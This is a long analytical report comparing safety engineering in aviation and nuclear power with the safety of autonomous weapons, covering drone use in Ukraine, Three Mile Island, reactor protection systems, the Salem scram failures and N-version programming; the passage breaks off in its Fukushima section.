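# What aviation and nuclear power teach about the safety of autonomous weapons

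## Autonomous weapons and the basic ideas of safety engineering

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for more than forty years, most of them guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. Airliners and nuclear reactors have also relied for decades on automation that can kill people when it goes wrong. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators in both industries have developed methods for preventing such deaths, including designs that fail harmlessly, backup systems, official approval before use, and published inquiries after accidents. How much of this would work on a weapon is in dispute.

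### Who selects the target

The definition above, from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), depends only on whether a person or the machine selects the target. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control is not autonomous, as Anews noted in its coverage of the UN weapons talks in Geneva in November 2026, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. When the machine selects the target, the person who switched the weapon on may not know what it will strike, or when or where.

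A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave an old example in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is in a certain place fires a missile at it. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose that radar.

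The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead, also homes in on radar signals, but its crew send it to search an area and attack whatever suitable radar it finds there, which makes it fully autonomous. The two weapons differ more in the orders people give them than in their hardware. In the Department of Defense glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group" that an operator can select, while a model of tank is not. A person who orders a weapon to destroy a particular column of tanks has therefore selected the target, but if the order is to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley, the weapon makes the selection.

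An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets too, but its operator can watch it and stop an engagement. The usual example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Horowitz explained that when more missiles are coming than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the algorithm, and the gun then finds and shoots at them by itself. Being able to stop the gun helps only if the operator can recognise a mistake and react before the damage is done, and there is little time for that when a missile is seconds away.

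Many people find these categories unsatisfactory. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in 2019, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, that no clear technical distinction separates automated from autonomous systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, when the targets may be selected by software further back that merges sensor data and directs many drones at once. If so, a safety inspector who examined only the drone would miss the component that makes the lethal choice.

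### Fixed rules and learned recognition

About 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, by Horowitz's count. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, lists Phalanx, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles and the Harpy among the weapons that can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow rules written by programmers, such as treating an object as a threat if it approaches above a certain speed on a certain heading. Both have been involved in fatal accidents, but engineers could afterwards trace each output to the rule that produced it.

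Newer drones recognise targets with an image classifier, a program that engineers train on thousands of labelled pictures until it sorts new ones correctly. Horowitz describes a drone that flies to an area, examines objects one at a time, and attacks any it classifies as a Russian tank. The classifier learns what a tank looks like from its training pictures, not from a programmer's description, and its behaviour on pictures unlike those is hard to predict. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany and would assign high confidence to its wrong answers.

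ARI also calls such systems non-deterministic, which is probably the wrong criticism. Horowitz describes a *deterministic* algorithm trained on data, and once trained, a classifier will normally give the same answer for the same picture every time. The problem is that nobody can tell in advance what answer it will give for an untested picture. The surroundings have also changed. Phalanx searches for fast objects in open air over the sea, whereas a drone that targets vehicles has to search among roads, villages and farm machinery.

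### What is in use in Ukraine and Russia in late 2026

Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, CSIS reports. Most of them depend on a continuous link to a pilot, and jamming cuts the link, so manufacturers have automated the last stretch of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports from a test outside Kyiv of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steered it with a control stick, selected a moving car and waited for a red flash that confirmed the lock. Then he let go, and the onboard computer, which takes control for the last 500 metres, flew the drone to the car.

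By the definition above, this drone is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the car, although the press and the maker call it autonomous. The Bumblebee, a drone from companies led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is also semi-autonomous. According to Transformer, it completes an attack alone once a person has selected the target.

Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting and destroying a target, according to *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, an article by the news agency РБК-Украина. Taken literally, the ban would outlaw the Lupynis. It presumably covers only the decision to strike, not the steering, because the agency also cites a Ukrainian major who describes drones that lock on to a target and follow it over the last metres while a person gives the final command.

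There is one claimed exception, from about 2024. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that a military unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters that flew 3 to 5 kilometres to the front and attacked whatever they found in a set zone. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, presented this as the first autonomous killing of humans. The evidence is thin. According to *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, in which the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN relays New Scientist's report, the drones sent back no video, Kokhanovskyi was not present, and the defence ministry did not answer questions. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several soldiers and one truck among the targets hit.

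The Russian case is stronger, though it has gaps. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the drone's operators had sent it to the station and that software on board then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) summarise the newspaper's findings.

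They offered several kinds of evidence. The drone carried an Nvidia computing module, which shows little more than that it could have run a classifier, and Nvidia points out that the part has many uses. Recovered drones lacked communication antennas, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This suggests that no pilot was steering at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The best evidence is unencrypted data from drones that failed to explode, in which investigators found images from the flight and code that showed which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. That data came from other drones, so the conclusion about the one that killed three people is an inference, and it comes from one side in the war.

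Even if every detail is right, the label is arguable. The operators chose the station and the software chose the tank, so someone could argue that people had selected the target and the machine only refined the aim. The investigators' reading is that the machine made the final selection. That seems the better reading if the software was searching for a class of object, but a court or a treaty body could debate the question at length.

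CSIS is no clearer about Russia as a whole. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with a drone called the V2U, but a few pages later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Weapons in Ukraine routinely guide themselves to targets that a person chose. Russia has very probably tried letting software choose the targets, but outsiders cannot judge on what scale. Automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to remarks by Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reported in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). A safety engineer would want to know how often those errors occur and how serious they are.

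### The vocabulary of safety, by way of a lift

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a loaded lift car hanging over a deep shaft. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Suppose a lift door bruises somebody's arm once a year, and the car falls and kills ten people once in 100,000 years. Multiplying probability by severity gives an average of one bruise a year from the door and one death every 10,000 years from the car. Engineers usually also set a maximum probability for each grade of severity, with lower limits for worse outcomes.

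A safe state is one that a system can enter when something fails and in which it does no serious harm. For the lift, that is a stationary car with the brake on. Fail-safe design makes foreseeable failures lead to the safe state. Springs press the lift's brake shut unless an electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car without anyone having to notice a fault or decide what to do.

Redundancy means having several components that can each perform the same function. A lift hangs from several steel ropes, any one of which can hold it. If each of two ropes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking in a given year, and the breaks are independent, the chance that both break is one in a million. If a leaking roof also corrodes both ropes together, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking both, the total rises about a hundredfold, and a third rope of the same steel under the same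 leak would hardly help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Their remedy is diversity, which means making the backups different from each other. For example, a lift also has clamps that do not depend on the ropes. A speed governor makes them grip the guide rails when the car moves too fast.

A lift's ropes, brake, clamps and the buffers at the bottom of the shaft form a defence in depth, a series of barriers each meant to hold if the one before it fails. Certification is an authority's formal finding, made before the public rides, that the lift meets stated requirements.

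The lift is an easy case because stopping is nearly always safe, though not in a burning building. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. Whether a safe state exists depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine.

### Why aviation and nuclear power

Both industries have had to deal with rare, catastrophic failures. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. In that time, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi wrecked five reactor cores, about one for every 4,000 years of reactor operation. This is a historical average across designs that varied widely in quality, so it does not predict the rate for a modern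 plant. Engineers cannot learn mainly from accidents this rare, so they have to argue from the design, beforehand, that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

Like Phalanx operators, pilots and reactor operators also spend much of their time supervising automation and must step in when it fails. After an airliner crash or a reactor meltdown, investigators generally publish a detailed account, including what the crew saw and did. Driverless cars have a much shorter record, though they might look like a closer match. Transformer notes that Waymo's cars work only in carefully mapped places, and only after years of collecting data over millions of miles.

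War undermines nearly all the assumptions behind these methods. The calculation for the lift's two ropes assumes that nobody is trying to break them. An enemy will try to make a weapon fail, so the Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attacks among the causes of failure. Holding fire may look like a safe state to a bystander, but it may be fatal to the crew of a ship under attack, and the Department adds that reducing failures does not mean never engaging. A fail-safe machine stops when it loses its signal, whereas engineers give drones autonomy over the last kilometre so that they can continue without one. ARI similarly argues that jamming is the best military argument for autonomy but also cuts off the person who could have called off the attack. Certification requires a stable description of where and how a system will operate, and conditions at the front keep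 changing. War can also prevent the independent investigation and publication that accident reports depend on.

Some of these methods may still work in war. A spring-loaded brake, for example, engages when the power fails, whatever the cause. This report examines accidents, designs and rules in the two civil industries, and weapons that have already gone wrong, to find which methods depend on conditions that war removes.

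## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators misled by their instruments

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, ten miles southeast of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. John Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called this first failure small and unimportant. Three hours later the reactor's core was severely damaged. The automatic shutdown and emergency cooling had both worked, but the crew had turned the cooling down because their instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water when it was running dry.

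Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to find out what had happened. Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it.

### How the plant worked

In a reactor of this type, pumps drive water past the hot fuel and on to the steam generators, where it heats a separate circuit of water, the feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives a turbine. The water around the fuel must stay liquid, so a large tank, the pressuriser, keeps it under high pressure. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, the tank usually held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam on top. The steam acts as a cushion because it compresses easily and water hardly does. A relief valve on the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. If that valve sticks open, operators can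 close a second one, the block valve, to stop the leak.

### The first eight minutes

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission, describes the early events almost second by second. The feedwater pumps stopped, and within two seconds the turbine shut down as well. Without its usual way of shedding heat, the reactor water grew hotter and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 per cent as much heat as fission had.

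The pressure now fell, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically. An operator saw them running, but their water could not reach the steam generators because a valve on each line was closed, and the generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Each of these valves had a warning light on the panel. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, opened the valves at eight minutes. The delay did little damage in itself, but it gave the crew a second problem to solve.

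Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure triggered the high-pressure injection pumps, which began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. This was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, the other operator, shut one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Over the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could have supplied about three times that at full flow, but the crew had reduced the flow too far for them to keep up. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the pumps alone.

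### Two hours with an open valve

Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water around the fuel began to boil. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, the concrete shell around the reactor. At 4:20 neutron detectors gave unusually high readings because steam was displacing water in the core. The crew did not connect either sign with a leak. Soon after 5:00 the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. To protect the pumps, the crew stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

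At about six, Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked on a conference call whether anyone had closed the block valve. The crew closed it at 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. It is unclear whether they did so because of his question. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

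Nearly another hour passed before the crew turned the injection pumps back up. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core stood above the water. The metal tubes around roughly 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed, but almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant. *Three Mile Island Accident*, a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

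### The light showed a command

The crew thought the relief valve had closed because of a light on the panel. Electric power held the valve open, and cutting the power was supposed to let it shut. The light showed only that the power had gone off, not whether the valve had closed. It was therefore misleading when the valve stuck open, which is when operators most needed to know its position.

The President's Commission found that the plant's owners had installed this light because the relief valve had stuck open at the same reactor a year earlier. But the light could not detect a stuck-open valve.

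The operators also had evidence from a thermometer on the drain pipe that carried hot water and steam from the open valve. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. The pipe reached 285°F that morning. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe was always hot, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs. He attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Because management had tolerated the leak, the operators could no longer rely on the pipe's temperature as an independent check on the light.

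An accident at the Swiss Beznau plant in August 1974 suggests how a better indicator might have helped. A relief valve broke and stayed open, and Lafaille, Galletly and Cecchi (1974), in *Technical Report on Beznau Unit One Incident of August 20, 1974*, describe much the same pattern of falling pressure, boiling and a rising water level in the pressuriser. Staff told them that an operator shut off the leaking line two to three minutes after the reactor shut down, compared with more than two hours at Three Mile Island. The Beznau control room reportedly had a mechanical indicator of the valve's true position. The difference in time is large, but this is a single case, and the two plants differed in other ways.

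### Why cutting the cooling looked right

The crew judged how much water was in the whole system from the level in the pressuriser. This normally works, but it failed when there was a leak at the top of the pressuriser and water was boiling in the core. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system emptied.

Instructors had taught the operators never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, the pressure is hard to control and the equipment may be damaged. Frederick told the President's Commission that the fast-rising water level made him believe too much water was going in, and cutting the flow was the correct response to that belief.

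The falling pressure should have warned the crew, but nobody had prepared them for a high water level and low pressure together. The manufacturer's training simulator could not produce that combination. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 a.m. and had never seen it either.

Engineers had built the same assumption into the machinery at Beznau. As Lafaille and colleagues explain, emergency injection there started only when both the pressure and the pressuriser level were low. The misleading level kept the pumps off until after the operator had closed the leak. At Three Mile Island, the operators relied on the level in this way, but the automatic system did not.

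Alarms made the diagnosis harder. More than 100 went off early on, and the crew had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Faust said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave them no useful information. The computer that printed a record of the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days, so operators were used to working with lit alarms. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. The layout of the control panel was also a problem, because some important indicators were on the back.

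### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a nearly identical Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the injection, as Frederick would. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

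Several people understood how much worse the incident could have been. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that the core might well have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company asked it to give operators more precise instructions. The President's Commission found that this request "fell between the cracks". An NRC official raised the danger in January 1978. That April, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another electricity producer, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis and waited nine months for a reply. Neither the company nor the regulator alerted the other plants. The company had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants.

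Even if the manufacturer had sent a bulletin, the utility might not have taught its lesson to Frederick. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and passing them on could take months. The training department held only one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

### Was it operator error?

In its preface, the President's Commission named inappropriate actions by the people running and supervising the plant as the major cause, but in its first formal finding it blamed "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures". The failures it listed went well beyond the control room. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 study had found small leaks much more likely and no less dangerous. By that study's figures, American reactors had already run long enough for the country to expect an accident of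 this kind. The Commission also reported that the relief valve did not count as "safety-related" equipment because a block valve stood behind it. The utility therefore left the relief valve out of its quality checks, even though the block valve was useful only if somebody realised that the relief valve had failed.

There are good reasons to fault the crew. Cutting the injection wrecked the core, and they disregarded a written instruction about the pipe temperature. Devanney, who tells the Davis-Besse story in a newsletter, points out that the operators there found the leak in 20 minutes, even though they also had no direct sign that the valve was open.

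But the crew at the other plant also cut the injection first. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake in response to the same readings, the cause is probably something they shared, in this case the reactor design and the guidance that came with it. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, argues that the crew responded to those symptoms as they had been trained to. The plant's operators had also scored above the national average in their licensing examinations, so they were not weak candidates. "Operator error" correctly identifies the action that destroyed the core but explains it poorly, because a utility that dismissed all four men on the shift would have left the next crew with the same light and the same training. The sociologist Charles Perrow later went further and argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems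 this complex.

### What changed afterwards

To fix the problem with the light, the NRC required control rooms to show the position of relief and safety valves, according to its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. It also required plants to test these valves under accident conditions. The NRC's *Task I.A.4* set the goals of using simulators to give operators realistic practice with several failures and errors at once and to make them better at diagnosis.

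Utilities also rewrote their emergency procedures. The older ones were organised by type of accident, so a crew that misidentified the accident would follow the wrong instructions. The newer ones start from symptoms such as pressure and temperature, so operators can keep the core cool before they know what has broken. The industry set up a peer-review body too. The NRC credits the reforms with a significant improvement in safety, though it is partly judging its own work.

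### What a weapon's operator can see

The Belfer Center commentary *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island* compares the accident with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its general rule is that designers must give operators enough information to form a full mental picture of the system's condition at any moment. The rule applies almost unchanged to the autonomous weapon itself.

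Suppose an operator calls off a drone's attack and the screen changes to "aborted". If the screen changes as soon as the console transmits the order, it has the same fault as the relief-valve light, because jamming may have blocked the order and the drone may still be attacking. A better design has the drone check its own state and report back. Until the report arrives, the screen shows "unconfirmed" and the time of the last contact. This design cannot restore a jammed link, but the operator knows not to count on the abort.

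Identifying a target is much harder than checking a valve. An engineer can attach a sensor to a valve to measure whether it is open, but no sensor measures whether a truck belongs to the enemy or whether the people beside it are soldiers. A person or a program has to infer this from shape, heat, speed and radio signals. The word "tank" on a screen is therefore more like the pressuriser level than the valve light. The pressuriser level usually indicates whether the reactor has enough cooling water, but it can mislead even when every instrument works, as it did in 1979 when steam in the cooling system kept the level high. Unlike the reactor crew, users of autonomous weapons also face an enemy who builds decoys to cause such errors.

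Designers can still show operators the evidence behind the label, such as the image itself, its age, and any measurement that conflicts with the conclusion. At Three Mile Island, the pressure and the pipe temperature both contradicted what the crew believed. A display that showed these readings beside the valve light might have helped the crew, who had two hours to think. The crew of a Phalanx gun have seconds, and extra evidence could become another flood of alarms. The quadcopters in the Ukrainian drone maker's account sent back no video, so their operators had no evidence to examine.

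This weakens the assurance that a person can always stop the weapon. Frederick had full authority over the automatic system and used it to turn off cooling that the reactor needed. An operator who relies on a wrong label may likewise let a mistaken attack continue, or call off a necessary one. If no display can establish what the target is, commanders have to reduce the risk before launch by limiting where and when the weapon may search.

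## Automatic reactor shutdown: fail-safe design and its limits

The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island worked without any decision by the control room staff. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip or a scram, and the equipment that triggers it is the reactor protection system. These systems combine redundancy with a fail-safe default, but one at a New Jersey plant failed twice in four days in 1983.

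### How the protection system works

The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, describes the version made by the manufacturer Combustion Engineering. Ten conditions can shut down the reactor, including high power, low coolant flow and high pressure. Four separate instruments measure each condition, and each feeds its own channel, which signals for a shutdown if the reading reaches a set limit. The reactor shuts down if at least two of the four channels signal for the same condition, so one signal for low pressure and another for high power would not be enough.

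The manual explains why the designers chose four channels. A single instrument that stuck at a normal reading would prevent a necessary shutdown. With two instruments, either of which can trip the reactor, one false reading shuts the plant down unnecessarily. Requiring two of three instruments to agree solves both problems, since one faulty instrument can neither cause a trip nor block one. But technicians have to test the channels while the reactor runs, and testing one of the three leaves two, either of which can cause a false trip. With a fourth channel, technicians can take one out of service and the other three still vote two out of three. For each condition, the plant issues only one key for taking a channel out of service, so nobody can switch off two at once.

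Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. While readings are normal, current through a chain of relays keeps a set of circuit breakers closed, and these supply power to the electromagnets. Two matching votes interrupt the current, which opens the breakers and cuts power to the electromagnets, and the rods fall. The rods also fall if the protection system loses all power, on the same principle as the lift's spring-loaded brake. Losing only one of the system's four power supplies neither shuts down the reactor nor prevents a shutdown.

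The protection system also has its own sensors, separate from those of the control system that runs the plant from minute to minute. If one pressure gauge served both systems and stuck at a low reading, the control system would keep raising the pressure and the protection system would never detect the rise. US regulations require the separation so that a fault in the controls cannot disable the shutdown.

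### The arithmetic of four copies

Suppose each channel has a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing to vote when it should. The system needs two votes, so it fails only if three or four channels fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability is

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ ≈ 0.000000004,

or about 4 in a billion. The factor of 4 is there because any one of the four channels could be the survivor.

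Now suppose that 5 per cent of channel failures come from a cause that disables all four at once, such as a technician calibrating every instrument from the same wrong table. The chance of losing all four this way is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. That is more than 12,000 times the earlier figure, so independent failures add almost nothing to the total risk.

Adding more channels would hardly reduce the risk. With six channels, two of which must still vote for shutdown, the chance of enough independent failures falls to about 6 in a million billion, but the common cause still disables the system 5 times in 100,000. Halving the share of common-cause failures would halve the total risk. Adding a second shutdown system of a different design would reduce the risk much more, to about 5 in 10 million, even if that system failed once in every 100 attempts, provided that nothing disabled both systems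 together.

The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the true share is hard to measure because such failures are rare. But separate channels do contain the same kinds of part. The NRC's *Issue 115* points out that each analogue channel in the protection system made by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, relies on a comparator. A flaw in that type of comparator could therefore affect all the channels.

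### Salem, February 1983

Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, had two trip breakers in series, and either could cut the current to the control rods. On 22 February 1983, with the reactor at 20 per cent power, the water level in the steam generators fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. In their review, plant staff concentrated on why the shutdown had been needed and missed that the breakers had failed.

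The utility restarted the reactor the next day. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again, and this time about 25 seconds passed before operators tripped the reactor manually. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes these as the first cases in which a commercial US reactor failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage device released a latch when its current stopped, which made it fail-safe. A shunt coil needed current to force the breaker open. The automatic system used only the undervoltage device, while the manual switch used both. On both days the latches had jammed, and cutting the current could not free them. The shunt coil, though not fail-safe, still opened the breakers because it did not rely on loss of current to release the latch.

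Poor maintenance had worn the latches, according to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. As with the relief valve at Three Mile Island, the utility had misclassified the equipment, and the breakers were missing from its master list. The NRC had warned of closely related problems in two bulletins and a circular since 1977, and *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier cases in which one breaker of a pair had failed. Such a failure may be the first sign of a fault that both breakers share, but it is easy to treat as a success for redundancy because the other breaker still shuts the reactor down.

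The NRC (1983) answered questions about Salem in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden. A federal study had put the chance of a failure to scram at 3.6 in 100,000 per attempt. If the two failures at Salem had been independent, the chance of two in a row would have been about one in 800 million. The second came three days after the first because nobody had repaired the latches. The Commission told Biden that the reactor had run for those three days without a working protection system, and it proposed a penalty of $850,000. Counting the Salem failures would roughly double the NRC staff's estimate of the failure rate.

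Nobody was in serious danger, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. According to the letter, a manual shutdown within 30 seconds would be soon enough after any disturbance that plants expect. The crew on 25 February took nearly that long. The NRC estimated the combined chance that such failures would lead to core damage at about 1 in 200, without accounting for the low power.

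### The rule that followed

The NRC first made Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants connect the shunt coil to the automatic system. In June 1984 it adopted a broader rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. It requires every pressurised-water reactor to have equipment, separate from the trip system and of a different kind, to stop the turbine and start the emergency feedwater if the rods fail to drop. The rule also requires a complete second scram system at Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants, but not at Westinghouse plants such as Salem.

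At Calvert Cliffs, a Combustion Engineering plant in Maryland, a second shutdown system cuts power to the control rods at a different point and uses four pressure instruments. It relies on the same rods as the first system, so it would not help if they jammed. Boiling-water reactors must also be able to pump in a boron solution, which stops the chain reaction without any rods.

The regulator had been slow to act. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* traces the concern to the mid-1960s and describes a decade of rival studies by the regulator and the industry. The group considers the rule "too little, too late", because other measures had already reduced the hazard. NRC staff had earlier considered requiring a second scram system but found no completely acceptable design. After Salem, it was harder to claim that four-in-a-billion calculations described real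 plants, though some technical arguments remained unsettled.

### Twenty-seven versions of a firing decision

Copying a program gives no protection against a flaw in it, because every copy has the flaw. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. The theory was that the teams would make different mistakes, so a majority vote among the programs would usually be right.

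Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the theory on a weapon's firing decision. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that judged whether simulated radar echoes came from a threat and signalled whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every version on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

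Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number.

The shared mistakes came from difficulties in the problem itself. For instance, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers when the computer rounded the numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the shared errors. Students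 at the two universities also made the same errors, so a common teacher does not explain them.

In the published counts, a single version failed on average about 700 times in the million cases. If three versions are drawn at random, at least two fail together in about 37 cases on average, compared with about one if their failures were independent. Voting would therefore have made failure about 19 times rarer, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a failure rate more than 30 times lower than the real one.

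Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications, and they do not conclude that the method is useless. The programs in their experiment were written by students and had at most about 1,000 lines. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue more generally that at the very low failure rates demanded of life-critical software, no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently. A designer can use diverse programs but should not multiply their failure rates together.

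N-version programming has become popular again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Ten versions from one model may share more mistakes than ten from different people, since the model learned from one body of code. Anyone relying on such versions would first need to test how often they share mistakes.

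### Software and AI in American reactors

Since the 1990s, the NRC has required a company proposing a digital protection system to consider a software flaw that disables every channel at once and show that the plant could cope. The usual solution is a backup that does not use the same software. In 2023 the Commission loosened this policy, and a company may now use a risk assessment to argue that a particular failure does not justify an automatic backup of this kind. The Commission still expects displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, though a company can propose a comparably safe alternative.

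The NRC has done less on AI. Its 2023 strategic plan is largely about preparing staff to assess AI in plants. The plan sorts possible uses by how much they leave to the machine, from software that advises a person to software that acts alone, and the NRC expects to apply closer scrutiny as the machine's role grows. The plan does not provide a method for licensing a trained model to shut down a reactor.

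Other fields have the same gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics, calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. A technician can test a trip channel, which compares one number with a limit, by feeding in false readings, but no comparably short test exists for a program that recognises tanks.

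### Fukushima Unit 1: when closing the valves was harmful

A system that detects a fault by vote or comparison still needs a safe action to take. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals near Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. This works because a stopped train is nearly always safe.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the designers of Unit 1 had chosen a safe state that did not suit the accident that occurred. The reactor had two isolation condensers, a simple form of emergency cooling. Steam rose from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of cool water, condensed, and ran back down by gravity. The system needed no pumps, so it was well suited to a power failure. But its pipes ran outside the containment vessel, so a break would have released radioactive steam. A detection circuit therefore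 closed valves on the pipes if it detected a break. The designers also made the circuit close the valves if it lost its control power, because it could then no longer detect a break.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies. The circuit that detected pipe breaks in one reactor's cooling system lost its control power and sent a signal to close the system's valves, even though the pipes were probably intact and the reactor badly needed cooling.

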